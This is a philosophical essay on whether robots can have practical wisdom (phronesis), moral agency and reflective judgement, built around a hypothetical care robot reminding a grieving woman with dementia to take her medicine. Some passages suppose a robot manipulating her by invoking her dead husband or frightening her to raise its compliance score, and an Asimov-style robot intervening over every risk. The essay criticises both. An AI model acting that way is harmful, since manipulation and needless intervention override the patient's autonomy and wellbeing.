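# Artificial Phronesis, Autonomy and Agency in Robot Moral Reasoning

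## The basic ideas of practical wisdom, moral agency and robot decision-making

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, is the virtue of seeing what a particular situation requires and deciding well what to do. Philosophers of robotics ask whether a machine could have practical wisdom, moral agency or autonomy. A moral agent is a being whose actions are its own and can be morally right or wrong. For engineers, autonomy means carrying out a task without direct human input, while for philosophers in Kant's tradition it means governing oneself by principles one recognises as binding. Much of the debate concerns weaker senses of these terms, which drop or relax some condition that humans meet, such as consciousness. For example, the philosopher John Sullins has proposed artificial phronesis, a functional equivalent of practical wisdom in a designed computational system, as a goal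 for robots.

A hypothetical care robot looks after a woman with early dementia. It has instructions to remind her each evening to take her medicine and to report refusals to her daughter. When it reminds her tonight, she says no, explaining that it is the anniversary of her husband's death and she wants to sit by herself. The robot could repeat the reminder, message the daughter at once, wait an hour and ask again, or say something about the husband first. Both instructions are clear enough, but they don't specify how soon to report a refusal, whether to ask again, or whether to acknowledge her grief. It isn't even obvious that her "no" is a refusal, since she may only mean "not yet".

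Real products have come close to this. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a demonstration video of a simple mobile robot that did little more than set and give reminders. The robot asked a woman whether she had taken her medication, told her to show her empty pillbox, and lectured her on the medication's importance. A relative watched over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that the woman knew. Anderson and Anderson object that, if she was a competent adult, the lecture showed little respect for her, and that the watching seemed to violate her privacy. It is unclear whether the woman in the invented case is competent. Many people with early dementia can still decide most things for themselves, so somebody also has to judge whether she can decide about tonight's dose.

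### Aristotle on phronesis

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines phronesis by distinguishing it from other ways in which people get things right. He first divides the reasoning part of the soul into a part that contemplates what cannot be otherwise and a part that calculates, or deliberates, about what can. Nobody deliberates about the theorems of geometry, since there is nothing to decide. Phronesis belongs to the calculating part because it concerns actions, which a person might or might not do.

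This sets phronesis apart from episteme, or scientific knowledge. Episteme in Aristotle's strict sense is knowledge of necessary truths, and a person who has it can demonstrate those truths from first principles and teach them. No such demonstration could establish that the robot should wait an hour, because the answer depends on what the medicine is, how the woman has been this week and what she means by her refusal, all of which could have been different.

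Techne, or craft, is harder to tell from phronesis, or practical wisdom, because both deal with things that can be otherwise. Aristotle distinguishes them by their ends. A maker aims at a product separate from the making, whereas good action is its own end. He also holds that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs unwittingly, since a potter who deliberately throws a crooked pot still has the skill. In practical wisdom, deliberate error is worse, because knowingly acting badly shows a lack of it. The distinction affects how one would assess a care robot. Judging the robot by the number of doses swallowed treats care as a craft with a product, so bullying a patient into taking her pill would count as a success.

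After ruling out episteme and techne, Aristotle defines practical wisdom as "a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". It concerns the good life in general, not just a part of it such as health or strength. His example is the statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people generally. The philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things, but people said they lacked practical wisdom because they did not know what was to their own advantage.

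Why should phronesis require a grasp of particulars as well as general truths? Aristotle answers with a homely example. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but does not know which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. Someone who knows merely that chicken is wholesome has a better chance. Deliberation can therefore fail at either level. A carer might believe, correctly, that grieving people need patience, and miss the fact that this evening's refusal is grief. Another carer might see the grief at once and hold the false general belief that grief excuses any missed dose. Aristotle calls the grasp of the particular a kind of perception, though not the perception of colours or sounds. He compares it to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle. Argument stops there, and one either sees it or doesn't. (Kant later drew a related line between determinative judgement,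 which brings a case under a rule already in hand, and reflective judgement, which has to find the rule.)

Practical wisdom also requires experience because it deals with particulars. Aristotle observes that young people can become excellent mathematicians but are not expected to have practical wisdom, since mathematics works by abstraction while particulars become familiar only with time. He therefore advises listening to older and experienced people even when they offer no proof, because experience has taught them to see situations correctly. A computer model can draw on records of far more evenings of care than any nurse has worked, but it is unclear whether records count as experience in the relevant sense. Aristotle says that young men who talk about philosophy and natural science merely use the proper language without conviction, and a sceptic could say the same of talking machines.

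Cleverness, *deinotes* in Greek, is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also requires a good goal, because cleverness works equally well for a bad one. Suppose the care robot's software detected that the resident complies most readily when she is tired, or when someone tells her that her husband would have wanted it. Exploiting this every night might be very effective, and it would be cleverness in Aristotle's sense.

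Practical wisdom also requires a good end, which Aristotle ties to virtue of character, meaning courage, temperance, justice and the other settled dispositions to choose and feel well. Practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best. He argues that this premise is evident only to a good person, since wickedness distorts one's view of the starting points of action, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. Virtue of character in turn requires practical wisdom. A child may have a natural tendency to kindness or bravery, but without practical wisdom such tendencies do harm, like a powerful body that moves without sight and falls heavily.

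Aristotle also says that virtue makes us aim at the right mark while practical wisdom makes us take the right means. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, reject reading this as a division of labour. On their account, habits that a person absorbs uncritically from upbringing fall short of full virtue, and desires become right only once phronesis has reshaped them. If this is correct, an engineer could not produce phronesis by having people supply the goals and a machine work out how to reach them, because such a machine could at most be clever, however good the goals.

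Aristotle considers why anyone needs practical wisdom if they could obey someone who has it, just as people who want to be healthy follow a doctor's orders without studying medicine. He replies that a person can do everything a just person would do and still not be just, for example by acting unwillingly, in ignorance, or only because the law requires it. To be good, a person has to choose the acts for their own sake. On this view, a robot that carried out a wise nurse's instructions to the letter would do the right things but still lack practical wisdom. A family might reasonably be content with such a robot, at least in situations the nurse had foreseen.

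In one passage, Aristotle is less strict about who can have practical wisdom. He reports that people attribute it even to some of the lower animals, those that show foresight about their own lives. So a weaker sense of the term is as old as the theory. That sense doesn't transfer easily to robots, because these animals are looking after themselves, and a care robot has no obvious good of its own to look after.

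### Four functions of practical wisdom

Aristotle says little about how phronesis works, and present-day virtue theorists have tried to explain it. Kaldjian, Kristjánsson and McLoughlin (2026), in *Practical wisdom in medicine*, define practical wisdom as excellence in ethical decision-making and assign it four functions.

*Moral perception* is noticing that a moral issue has come up and grasping, at least broadly, which virtues it involves. In the care case, a log entry reading "20:00, dose declined" would record almost none of what there is to perceive. The woman's refusal expresses mourning, and her health, her say over her own evening, and the daughter's reliance on being told the truth are all at stake.

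Kristjánsson and colleagues use *emotional regulation* to mean something closer to bringing reason into an emotion than to suppressing it. A practically wise person notices that a feeling doesn't fit the situation and corrects the appraisal behind it, perhaps by reasoning with herself. A human carer might be irritated when the resident refuses medication for the third time in a week, or might feel such pity that she lets an essential dose go, and either feeling would need adjusting. Kristjánsson and colleagues also include understanding other people's emotions in this function. Software might do only this second part, classifying the resident's voice as sad and responding to the sadness with no feelings of its own to regulate. Whether that is half of the function or a substitute for it depends on why one thinks emotion matters.

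*Moral identity*, which Kristjánsson and colleagues call the blueprint, is a general picture of who one wants to be and of what makes a life go well. It need not be a philosopher's theory, and McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson (2025) insist in *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* that ordinary people can have it. A carer who thinks that mourning a husband belongs to a good life will not see tonight as a lapse in compliance. In *Promoting Human Development through Virtue*, Villacís and Vaccarezza (2025) call the blueprint the model's most complex component and admit that it is controversial. It also seems the hardest component to give to a robot. A designer can store a description of what the resident values, but it seems that a robot can have a picture of who it wants to be only if it wants to be a certain kind of agent.

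*Moral adjudication* settles conflicts between virtues. Honesty towards the daughter favours a prompt report, while compassion for the mother favours leaving her in peace. Sometimes one response can be both honest and compassionate. The robot might acknowledge the anniversary, tell the mother that her daughter will get a message if the medicine is still there at nine, ask once more, and then report both the refusal and the reason. On other evenings one consideration has to give way. If missing this particular medicine is dangerous, the robot should message the daughter at once.

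The philosopher Christian Miller doubts that a single trait could perform all these different functions, and complains that lists of them vary arbitrarily from author to author. Kaldjian and colleagues reply that they use "practical wisdom" as an umbrella term for functions that work together, and never meant a separate psychological entity. They concede that the term is worth having only if the whole explains and predicts more than the parts. Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*, compare practical wisdom to a decathlon, which cannot be reduced to its ten sports. They also describe a rival model in which practical wisdom is simply ethical expertise, and virtues such as courage and honesty are names for that expertise in particular domains.

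McLoughlin and colleagues developed a measure of practical wisdom and gave it to nationally representative samples in Britain and the United States. They found ten components, where the standard model had predicted four. Higher scores went with greater flourishing and predicted it two months later. The scores also helped predict a range of morally relevant outcomes beyond what people's basic moral values could explain. These results give some support to treating practical wisdom as a useful composite in human adults, though the number of components may not be four.

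The dispute matters in practice for robots because an engineer can build one component of practical wisdom and leave out the rest, whereas human beings acquire the components more or less together as they grow up. Kristjánsson and colleagues treat practical wisdom as a matter of degree, but a robot with good moral perception and no other component may still not have even a little of it. In the decathlon comparison, such a robot would be like an athlete who only throws the javelin, who would not count as a slightly successful decathlete.

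### Agents, patients and the workings of a robot

A moral agent can do right or wrong and, on most accounts, be held responsible for it. A moral patient can be wronged. Most adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. The resident is clearly a patient, since bullying or deceiving her would wrong her. She is also still an agent, because the refusal is her own act and she could treat her daughter unfairly. As her dementia advances, she may lose much of her agency, but she will remain as much a patient as before.

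Whether a robot can be a moral agent or a moral patient is unsettled. Anderson and Anderson report the philosopher Steve Torrance's view that only organic beings are genuinely sentient, and that only sentient beings can be "subjects of either moral concern or moral appraisal". On this view, a robot of metal and silicon is neither a patient, which is owed moral concern, nor an agent, which is open to moral appraisal. One could agree that both require sentience but doubt that sentience requires living tissue. Susan Leigh Anderson notes that the question of whether robots are patients matters for design, because a machine that guides its own conduct by moral principles needs a setting for whether to count its own interests. A machine that only advises people about how to treat other people does not need one, and she takes this as a reason to build advisers first.

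When the resident says "no", the robot's software has to turn sound and images into a command to a loudspeaker, a motor or a network connection. Written rules pair conditions with actions, such as sending a message to the daughter if the speech recogniser outputs a refusal. A planner uses a model of the situation, a list of possible actions and a prediction of each action's effects to search for the sequence that scores best against a goal. A learned model, usually a neural network, contains many numbers that training has adjusted until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the rule connecting a tone of voice with a response. A single robot can combine all three, for instance by using a learned model to recognise speech, a planner to choose the next step and a fixed rule to block a second dose.

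Moral considerations can enter through the wording of a rule, the planner's scoring or the choice of training examples. Planning suits an ethics of consequences because it compares predicted outcomes. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* treats a consequentialist robot as something engineers can build, but says it is much harder to think how they would build one with virtue ethics.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

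In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor ranks machines by how close they come to moral agency. The lowest rank consists of *ethical-impact agents*, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. This is a very weak sense of "agent", since a digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.

*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, typically safety or security, built into their design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount. It also checks that the funds are available and often limits daily withdrawals. He describes this as a kind of built-in virtue that comes from hardware or programming, whereas a person's virtue would come from habit.

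*Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting. The first law forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Moor does not recommend the laws. A robot assistant that applied the first law thoroughly would interfere with any of its owner's plans that carried some risk, and a care robot under the same law would presumably intervene over every missed pill.

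*Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements over a similarly wide range and can often justify them. They also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts and aims that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human. Moor thinks such robots are unlikely in the foreseeable future, if they are possible at all, and recommends explicit agents as the target for robot ethics.

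Whether the care robot is an implicit or explicit agent depends on how its makers built it. With a fixed reporting rule and a lock on the medicine drawer, it is an implicit agent. An explicit agent would have to represent the anniversary as a reason and weigh it against the dose and the daughter's claim to be told. Anderson and Anderson mention critics who find this distinction less sharp than Moor does, since a neural network that has learned to respond acceptably may fall between the two categories. Its responses were not programmed as constraints, but nobody can identify a principle that it applies either.

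The line between explicit and full agents raises a more serious question. Moor says that explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it, even though they may be machines with no consciousness. Aristotle drew a very similar distinction between doing just acts and being just, but he held that a just person must choose the acts for their own sake. It is doubtful that a machine does this by processing ethical information, even very well. Of the four functions, Moor's explicit agent has something like moral perception and moral adjudication, but his definition does not mention the other two, a picture of the good life and emotions shaped by reason.

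Moor's proposal for testing such machines avoids this difficulty. Because people disagree about ethics, he would examine a robot's justifications rather than simply compare its decisions with human ones. If the justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be inductive evidence that the robot was competent in that area. He adds that even if a robot were competent to choose someone's next meal, she could justifiably prefer to choose for herself. Similarly, a robot could judge the woman's situation that evening perfectly and still not be the one who should decide about her medicine.

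## Artificial phronesis as a proposal for robots

Moor ranked machines by the kind of ethical processing they do, and an explicit ethical agent in his sense could still reason badly about ethics. John Sullins of Sonoma State University offers artificial phronesis as a standard for doing it well. In *Artificial Phronēsis*, a talk to computer scientists, Sullins (2020) claims that practical wisdom plays a primary role in high-level moral reasoning. He then asks whether people could program a functional equivalent into a machine, meaning something that does the same work by whatever means. He leaves open whether machines will ever have artificial phronesis, but claims that a machine would need it to be a moral agent equivalent to a human.

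Someone who agrees with Sullins that human-equivalent moral agency requires artificial phronesis, but thinks artificial phronesis is impossible, should conclude that no machine will ever be that kind of moral agent. Sullins claims only that artificial phronesis is necessary, so a machine that had it might still lack something else that human agency requires, such as consciousness. A robot that falls short of human-equivalent agency could still count as a moral agent of some sort under the weaker conditions Sullins argued for in 2006.

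Sullins aims to describe a computational system intentionally designed to interact ethically with people and other artificial agents, even in novel situations that need creative solutions. He doesn't claim that machines can become perfect moral agents, and he doesn't try to describe the phronesis of classical ethics in full or explain how phronesis works in human beings, either in theory or in the brain. So engineers need not wait for psychologists to agree on how many components human practical wisdom has. However, it is hard to check that a machine performs the same function as something nobody has fully described.

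In a later talk, *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech*, Sullins contrasts artificial phronesis with ordinary machine morality, which tries to give systems rudimentary moral reasoning. Artificial phronesis aims at actions that are wise and nuanced as well as acceptable. Suppose the care robot politely repeats its reminder once and then messages the daughter. Few people would call that wrong, but it ignores the anniversary, which a thoughtful carer would not do. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) reports that a 2021 chapter by Sullins distinguishes "artificial ethical agents", which apply ethical standards chosen by their designers, from "artificial moral agents", which deliberate for themselves and respond to context. According to Yang, the designers remain ultimately responsible for what an artificial ethical agent does.

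Sullins expects real systems to fall far short of artificial phronesis for the foreseeable future. He warns that machines may for some time only simulate ethical judgement, and that there is a constant danger of building something that merely seems ethical. This warning is in tension with his definition, because if a functional equivalent is enough, a simulation that performed every function of practical wisdom would have artificial phronesis. Sullins may want more than functional equivalence, but a more natural reading is that he has in mind a system that performs those functions only in the cases people have observed. For example, a robot that says "I'm sorry, you must miss him" whenever it hears the word "anniversary" would seem wise on the anniversary of a man's death but not at a couple's wedding anniversary.

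### Situations that happen only once

In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot* (2016), Sullins had already explained why he thinks robots need this ability. He describes phronesis as a skill of selection. Of the vast number of things an agent could do in any social situation, only a few are right, and the skilled person quickly discards the rest. The right actions are often difficult and disadvantageous to the agent, while the wrong ones can be easy and profitable. No rule of the form "in situation x, always do y" will pick out the right ones, because each consequential situation comes only once in a person's lifetime, so past information is never wholly sufficient for working out how to respond. A social robot has only its programming and its machine learning. If phronesis is a real human ability that neither programming nor past experience alone can supply, robots will never enter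 into meaningful relations with people.

The word "wholly" matters a lot here, because past experience isn't wholly sufficient for human beings either, and Aristotle thought that practical wisdom required a lot of it. Novelty alone also doesn't make a learned model fail. A speech recogniser can process new sentences because they resemble old ones in ways that its training has captured.

The harder problem is knowing which similarities matter. Suppose the woman says on Tuesday that it is the anniversary of her husband's death, then says so again on Thursday and Saturday, because her memory is failing and she believes it each time. A robot that had learned on Tuesday to wait an hour would wait again on Thursday because the words were the same. A good carer would realise that the situation had changed. She might still sit with the woman, but she would also tell the daughter or a nurse that something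 was wrong. The carer could not have worked this out from Tuesday evening alone. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, hold that no program could do what she does, but Sullins does not go that far.

Sullins looks for a solution in the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey. According to Sullins, Dewey expands Aristotle's conception of phronesis and tries to ground it in nature. Dewey thought that living creatures exercise intelligence when their habits stop working. They notice that something is wrong, try out possible actions in imagination, act, and learn from the result. If this is phronesis, humans may not be the only agents capable of it, and Sullins asks whether social robots might be capable of it too.

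Dewey's account makes the question easier to ask, since each of these steps sounds like something an engineer could attempt. Planners already compare predicted outcomes, and learning systems already adjust to results. But a capacity can be natural and still be out of reach for a robot, just as digestion is natural and no one expects a computer to digest by running a model of it. Dewey's creatures also have something to lose when their habits fail. For a robot, a person has to specify what counts as failure, which is what is in doubt on the Thursday evening.

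### AlphaGo and the Supreme Court Justice

In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a much longer list of what a machine would need: general moral understanding, perceptiveness about the particular situation, appropriate emotional attunement, a proper moral perspective, moral imagination and creativity, prudent deliberation, and moral choice. She holds that artificial agents have none of these. She calls phronesis the most demanding of Aristotle's virtues because it brings together all the faculties of mature moral agency.

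The nearest thing to artificial phronesis that Vallor finds is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Go better than the best human players. Go has too many possible positions for any computer to search them all, yet AlphaGo makes choices that are statistically prudent and look creative. Vallor counts this as a narrow excellence in choosing means to an end, which Aristotle would probably have called cleverness. But AlphaGo does not understand what its problem is in the real world, and she says it would not learn this no matter how many games it played.

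Vallor's 2016 comparison is dated in one respect. Today's language models learn from text that includes what people have written about illness and mourning, so their training has more to do with human life than a Go program's does. This doesn't show that a language model grasps what a husband's death means to his widow, but one can no longer argue that it fails to because its training contained only moves in a game.

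Vallor admits that the project may look ludicrous. She compares it to designing an automated legal aid program using a Supreme Court Justice's legal wisdom as the specification. She concludes that artificial phronesis is unrealisable for the foreseeable future but may be useful as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides and corrects work although nobody expects to reach it. Sullins makes similar forecasts about real machines. But if someone proved artificial phronesis impossible, he would lose his ultimate goal, while Vallor could go on using the ideal as before.

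### Zombies and phronetic machines

In *Can Phronetic Robots Be Engineered by Computational Logicians?*, Bringsjord (2016) describes a phronetic robot as one that deals with a moral dilemma by practical reasoning that is holistic, affective, balanced and creative. Engineers who build with logic need formal definitions, so he begins by formalising these four terms with help from Aristotle, Kant and Leibniz. He concludes that logicians cannot engineer a phronetic robot but can engineer a "zombie" one, and he says that his own laboratory has done so.

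A zombie in the philosophical sense behaves as a conscious being would but experiences nothing. Bringsjord's "yes" is therefore bolder than it sounds, because a zombie that reasoned through dilemmas as a wise person does would have a functional equivalent of practical wisdom, which Sullins thinks is a long way off. Since a zombie feels nothing, the "affective" part would have to mean something like registering the resident's grief and giving it weight. There is also a large gap between Bringsjord's laboratory demonstrations, which show that a robot can handle the dilemmas in them, and the ability Sullins describes, which is to act well in situations that nobody prepared.

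The philosopher Anne Gerdes takes a position close to Bringsjord's but puts more stress on the negative answer. *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics* considers an "as if" version of phronesis, which Gerdes understands as situational awareness. She allows that a robot might eventually have this ability but denies that it would be an ethical agent, because phronesis itself presumably can't be computed. The resident might reasonably care less than Gerdes does about whether the robot is an ethical agent, provided its awareness were good enough. But situational awareness does less than practical wisdom does, since one can be fully aware that someone is grieving and still respond in the wrong way.

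In *Ethics in autonomous robots as philosophy in silico*, Polak and Krzanowski (2020) argue that present robots are "ethical zombies" and that we should stop building such robots. They call them zombies because robots based on the Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step computation, reproduce moral behaviour without the mental capacities behind it. They also argue that robots can draw on far more facts, past decisions and outcomes than any human being, yet have not shown better ethics. They infer that a critical part of the fault lies in how robots get from facts to a decision.

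Polak and Krzanowski want robots to decide as they think a practically wise person does, by intuitively grasping the outcome of the particular case, without following a fixed procedure or deducing it from principles. Engineers could not program this ability in advance, so they would have to let the robot learn it from experience. Phronesis aims at a good life, but Polak and Krzanowski do not want the robot to pursue its own. They propose that it serve the best good of the human beings involved, though they allow other formulations. This gives a care robot a good to look after, but its designers have chosen that goal, so the robot may still be merely clever rather than practically wise.

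Polak and Krzanowski (2021), in *Towards Trusted AI (TAI)*, also hold that a robot's autonomy should include the ability to improve its own ethical skills, as well as the ability to act without supervision. They accept that an algorithm could not predict what such a robot would do and that the robot would not be transparent in the way that "explainable AI" requires. They think it matters more that the robot can justify its actions. An explanation of why the robot waited an hour might include the score its software gave to each option, whereas a justification would be that the woman was mourning and the dose could safely wait. People can weigh such a justification, but they also need to know that it influenced what the robot did. Sullins warns against the kind of system that would act on the scores and compose the justification afterwards.

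The proposal has a more basic difficulty. Polak and Krzanowski say that the limits of Turing machines would remain even in extended versions of the model, such as one that lets the machine choose its steps non-deterministically. A robot that learns from experience on an ordinary computer is still running a program with those limits, so by their own argument it should be another zombie, even if it is better trained. They also recommend developing phronetic ethics in computer simulations, partly because testing there is cheaper and safer, and partly because a programmer has to define terms that philosophers can leave vague. These are good reasons to run simulations, but a simulation on a computer cannot show how to overcome the limits of computers. In *Phronetic Robotics*, Krzanowski and Polak present the phronetic machine as a challenge to AI researchers and ask what it would look like. In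 *Phronetic Ethics in Social Robotics*, Polak and Krzanowski (2020) do propose a high-level architecture, but call many of their ideas speculative.

### Equivalent in what respect?

All these positions depend on which functions something must perform to count as a functional equivalent of practical wisdom, and the lists of those functions differ. A dialysis machine, for example, is a functional equivalent of the kidneys only if the function meant is filtering blood, because healthy kidneys also release a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells.

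*Artificial consciousness* (Chella, 2023) gives a list of requirements that an engineer could start work on. Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo who has collaborated with Sullins, says a wise artificial agent must understand who is involved and what is at stake, learn new contexts, and improvise on patterns it already has. It must also be aware of how other people may react, and revise its behaviour after analysing how an interaction went. Taken literally, the list includes nothing that a merely clever robot would lack, even one that had learned to get someone to take their tablets by invoking their dead husband.

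Something has to stop the robot from using what it understands in this way. *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design* (Pipitone, Chella and De Caro, 2026) lists moral motivation and emotional regulation alongside moral perception and deliberation. For a robot, motivation might mean reliably doing what it has judged right, even to its own disadvantage. Sullins says that right actions often disadvantage the agent, and the closest equivalent for a robot is probably a worse score on whatever measure its makers use. If they count doses swallowed, a functionally motivated robot would have to accept a missed dose when pressing further would be bullying. A planner that only maximises the dose count can't do this. Its makers would have to change what it maximises, and much of the moral judgement would then be theirs.

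It is also unclear who should judge whether the robot has succeeded. The daughter sees messages on her phone, a nurse sees the record of doses, and only the woman knows how the robot spoke to her, which she may have forgotten by morning. The best available test seems to be for experienced carers to review the whole evening, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine was on duty. But if, as Aristotle held, it takes practical wisdom to see what a situation requires, the reviewers need practical wisdom too. A panel that only checked compliance with the care plan would rate a rule-following robot highly. Ordinary people can probably tell whether an action was acceptable, but Sullins asks for wisdom, which is harder to judge.

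Sullins's definition also includes novel situations, so no fixed set of test cases can settle whether a robot has artificial phronesis, because designers can prepare a robot for any set they have seen. The judges would need to keep inventing new cases. The cases must also be broad in range, if Aristotle is right that practical wisdom concerns the good life in general. A robot that dealt well with refused medicine but was helpless when the woman wanted to give her savings to a stranger would have only a useful speciality. Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024), in *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*, describe experiments with a robot that reasons aloud, and claim only to be developing systems that display *aspects* of artificial phronesis. This leaves open whether those aspects would ever amount to the whole.

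The care robot would fail if its behaviour didn't respond to the features of the situation that matter. A single misjudged evening would not be enough, since good nurses have those and Sullins does not ask for perfection. Waiting forty minutes where a nurse would have waited an hour would not count as failure either. To test the robot, the judges could keep the woman's words the same but change the medicine to one that is dangerous to miss. If the robot waited just as long, it would have failed. They could also keep the medicine the same but have her mourn her sister instead of her husband. If the robot then treated her refusal as mere non-compliance, it would have learned how to respond to a husband's death but very little about grief in general. The Thursday evening would be a harder test of the same kind.

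A robot that telephoned a nurse on Thursday would be harder to assess. Knowing when to ask for help is part of practical wisdom, and a robot that recognised that it could not handle this repeated anniversary would have noticed a good deal. But if it telephoned whenever anything unfamiliar happened, the nurse would be supplying the practical wisdom, and the robot would not have artificial phronesis. Many families would still prefer that arrangement, and it might well be the right product to sell.

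### An ideal nobody expects to reach

An engineer might complain that none of this helps. She needs a specification that she can meet and test, and she seems to learn nothing new from a standard that every machine will fail for the foreseeable future. This is the complaint behind the Supreme Court comparison. Studying how to be a great judge wouldn't help someone write a program that helps tenants fill in forms.

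Vallor replies that the ideal serves a different purpose from a specification. She thinks it can motivate and sustain constructive criticism of more practical and tractable designs, and can counter reductive and rigid thinking in machine ethics. Suppose a team proposes to judge its care robot by the proportion of doses taken. Someone with Vallor's list in mind will ask how the robot handles a refusal that expresses grief, and whether it could raise its score by frightening people. The team can act on both questions without building a wise robot. They might add a category for refusals that need a human conversation, or forbid the robot to persuade by mentioning the dead husband. Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025) use the ideal differently in *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, where they study whether a robot can strengthen the practical wisdom of the person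 working with it.

The reply shows that an unreachable standard can still be useful, but it doesn't show that a design is better the closer it comes to the ideal. A robot that improvises boldly but perceives badly has one more of Vallor's capacities than a simple reminder robot that alerts the nurse after two refusals, yet it is probably worse to leave alone with someone who has dementia. So the engineer can use the ideal to find out what her design lacks, but she needs other grounds, such as evidence about what happens to residents, to decide which missing capacities to attempt and which to leave to people.

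## Reflective judgement, or judging without a given rule

On the Thursday evening of the repeated anniversary, the woman's words met the condition of the rule the care robot had learned on Tuesday, but the robot could not tell that the rule no longer suited the case. Immanuel Kant called the ability to tell whether a rule suits a case the power of judgement (*Urteilskraft*), and he argued that no number of rules can replace it.

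### Determinative and reflective judgement

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant defines the power of judgement as the ability to think of a particular thing as falling under a universal, which may be a rule, principle, law or concept. In determinative judgement, a person already has the universal and places the particular under it. In reflective judgement, she has only the particular and must look for a universal that fits. Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, illustrates both with a tree. Someone who knows what trees are can judge that an object is one. When she first saw a tree, she lacked the concept and could form it only by reflecting on that object and presumably on others like it. Adults may also have to construct a concept, and *Kant on judgment and grammars* gives the examples of a new kind of art work or social movement.

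Reflective judgement produces concepts that determinative judgement then uses. Once someone has the concept "tree", for example, she can apply it to every later tree. Similarly, the care robot's designers judge reflectively if they notice in its logs that some refusals need a human conversation and add a category for them. When the robot later sorts refusals into that category, it performs the task of determinative judgement, using a concept that people found.

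### The regress of rules

Kant had already argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that even determinative judgement cannot consist entirely of following rules. The care robot's instruction to report refusals can illustrate his argument.

1. A rule is general. The instruction covers many possible evenings and does not say whether tonight's "no" is a refusal.
2. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the rule applies to this case.
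3. Suppose a second rule settles that, such as "count a 'no' as a refusal if she understood the question".
4. The second rule is general too, so somebody has to decide whether she understood the question. A third rule for deciding that would raise the same problem.
5. If every application of a rule required another rule, nobody could ever finish applying one. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without a further rule to guide them.

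Kant concludes that judgement is "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced". More theory would not help the doctor in Dunn's example, who knows what typhoid is but fails to recognise it in a patient, or the lawyer, who understands the difference between homicide and manslaughter but cannot say which the defendant committed.

Having no rule for the case at all is different from having no rule for *applying* a rule, which happens in every judgement. Dumouchel (2019), in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, separates them by distinguishing three senses of "judging". The first is applying a rule, which he thinks artificial systems often do extremely well. The second is knowing when a rule applies, which is much harder for them because people have to settle in advance which types of case the rule covers. The third is discovering a new rule in an example. A nurse might break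 the ward's routine to sit with a mourning patient, and her colleagues might see that she was right and make it their practice. Dumouchel compares this third sense to precedents in common law, which sometimes change the meaning of the rule they fall under.

### Ess on phronesis as reflective judgement

In *Virtues, Robots, and Good Lives*, Charles Ess says that phronesis means both practical wisdom and the capacity for a reflective form of judgement. His first example is Sophocles' Antigone, who uses phronesis in deciding to bury her brother even though the ruler Creon has forbidden it on pain of death. Ess also cites Plato's description of the outstanding ship's pilot or doctor, who knows what is possible in his art and can correct his mistakes. Ess infers that phronesis includes learning from mistakes. A judgement that turns out badly can improve both a person's practical wisdom and her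 ability to judge the next case. He adds that everyone, not just professional philosophers, has to make such judgements throughout life.

Ess asked whether robots could make such judgements in the subtitle of his 2016 paper *Phronēsis for Machine Ethics?*, and in later work he doubts that they can. He relies partly on Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* separated judgement from calculation, and partly on the bioinformatician Katharina Zweig. In the title of her 2019 book, Zweig says that an algorithm has no sense of tact, by which she means a sense of what is socially appropriate, and she links tact to *Urteilskraft*. She bases her argument on the details of how people design algorithms and learning systems, and concludes that these systems cannot replicate qualitative judgements that depend on context, so humans have to make them. Ess says that phronesis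 is "arguably" beyond computational techniques and that they cannot *fully* replicate it, which leaves open the possibility that a machine could do part of what phronesis does.

Phronesis is hard to equate with reflective judgement, partly because Kant's reflective judgement is not in itself moral. A botanist who finds a concept for an unfamiliar plant judges reflectively, and so does a swindler who sees that none of the usual tricks will work on a victim and invents a new kind. The swindler has only what Aristotle called cleverness, without the desires and character that phronesis requires.

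Scholars also dispute whether Kant thought that moral judgement was reflective. Dunn argues that it is a kind of determinative judgement in which reflection plays a large part. Reason supplies a principle, for example that one should comfort people who grieve, but the principle doesn't determine which words to use or when to say them. Kant says that the moral law leaves some latitude here, and judgement has to find a particular act that carries out the principle. Onora O'Neill holds that this kind of judgement is neither determinative nor reflective, because both start from a particular that already exists, and an act that nobody has yet done does not. Dunn replies that Kant does speak of placing a *possible* action under a practical law. The care case fits either account quite well, because hardly anyone doubts that a widow deserves kindness on the anniversary, and the difficulty is deciding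 how to be kind when it is eight o'clock and the tablets are on the table.

Antigone is an awkward example for a similar reason. She has a rule, since family and religion require her to bury her brother, but Creon's decree contradicts it. Her decision takes courage and a view about which obligation matters more, but it is not obvious that she has to find a missing rule.

It seems better to treat reflective judgement as only one of the abilities that phronesis requires, since a robot that had it might still be merely clever. Phronesis requires it because a robot will sooner or later meet a case that its rules and categories do not suit.

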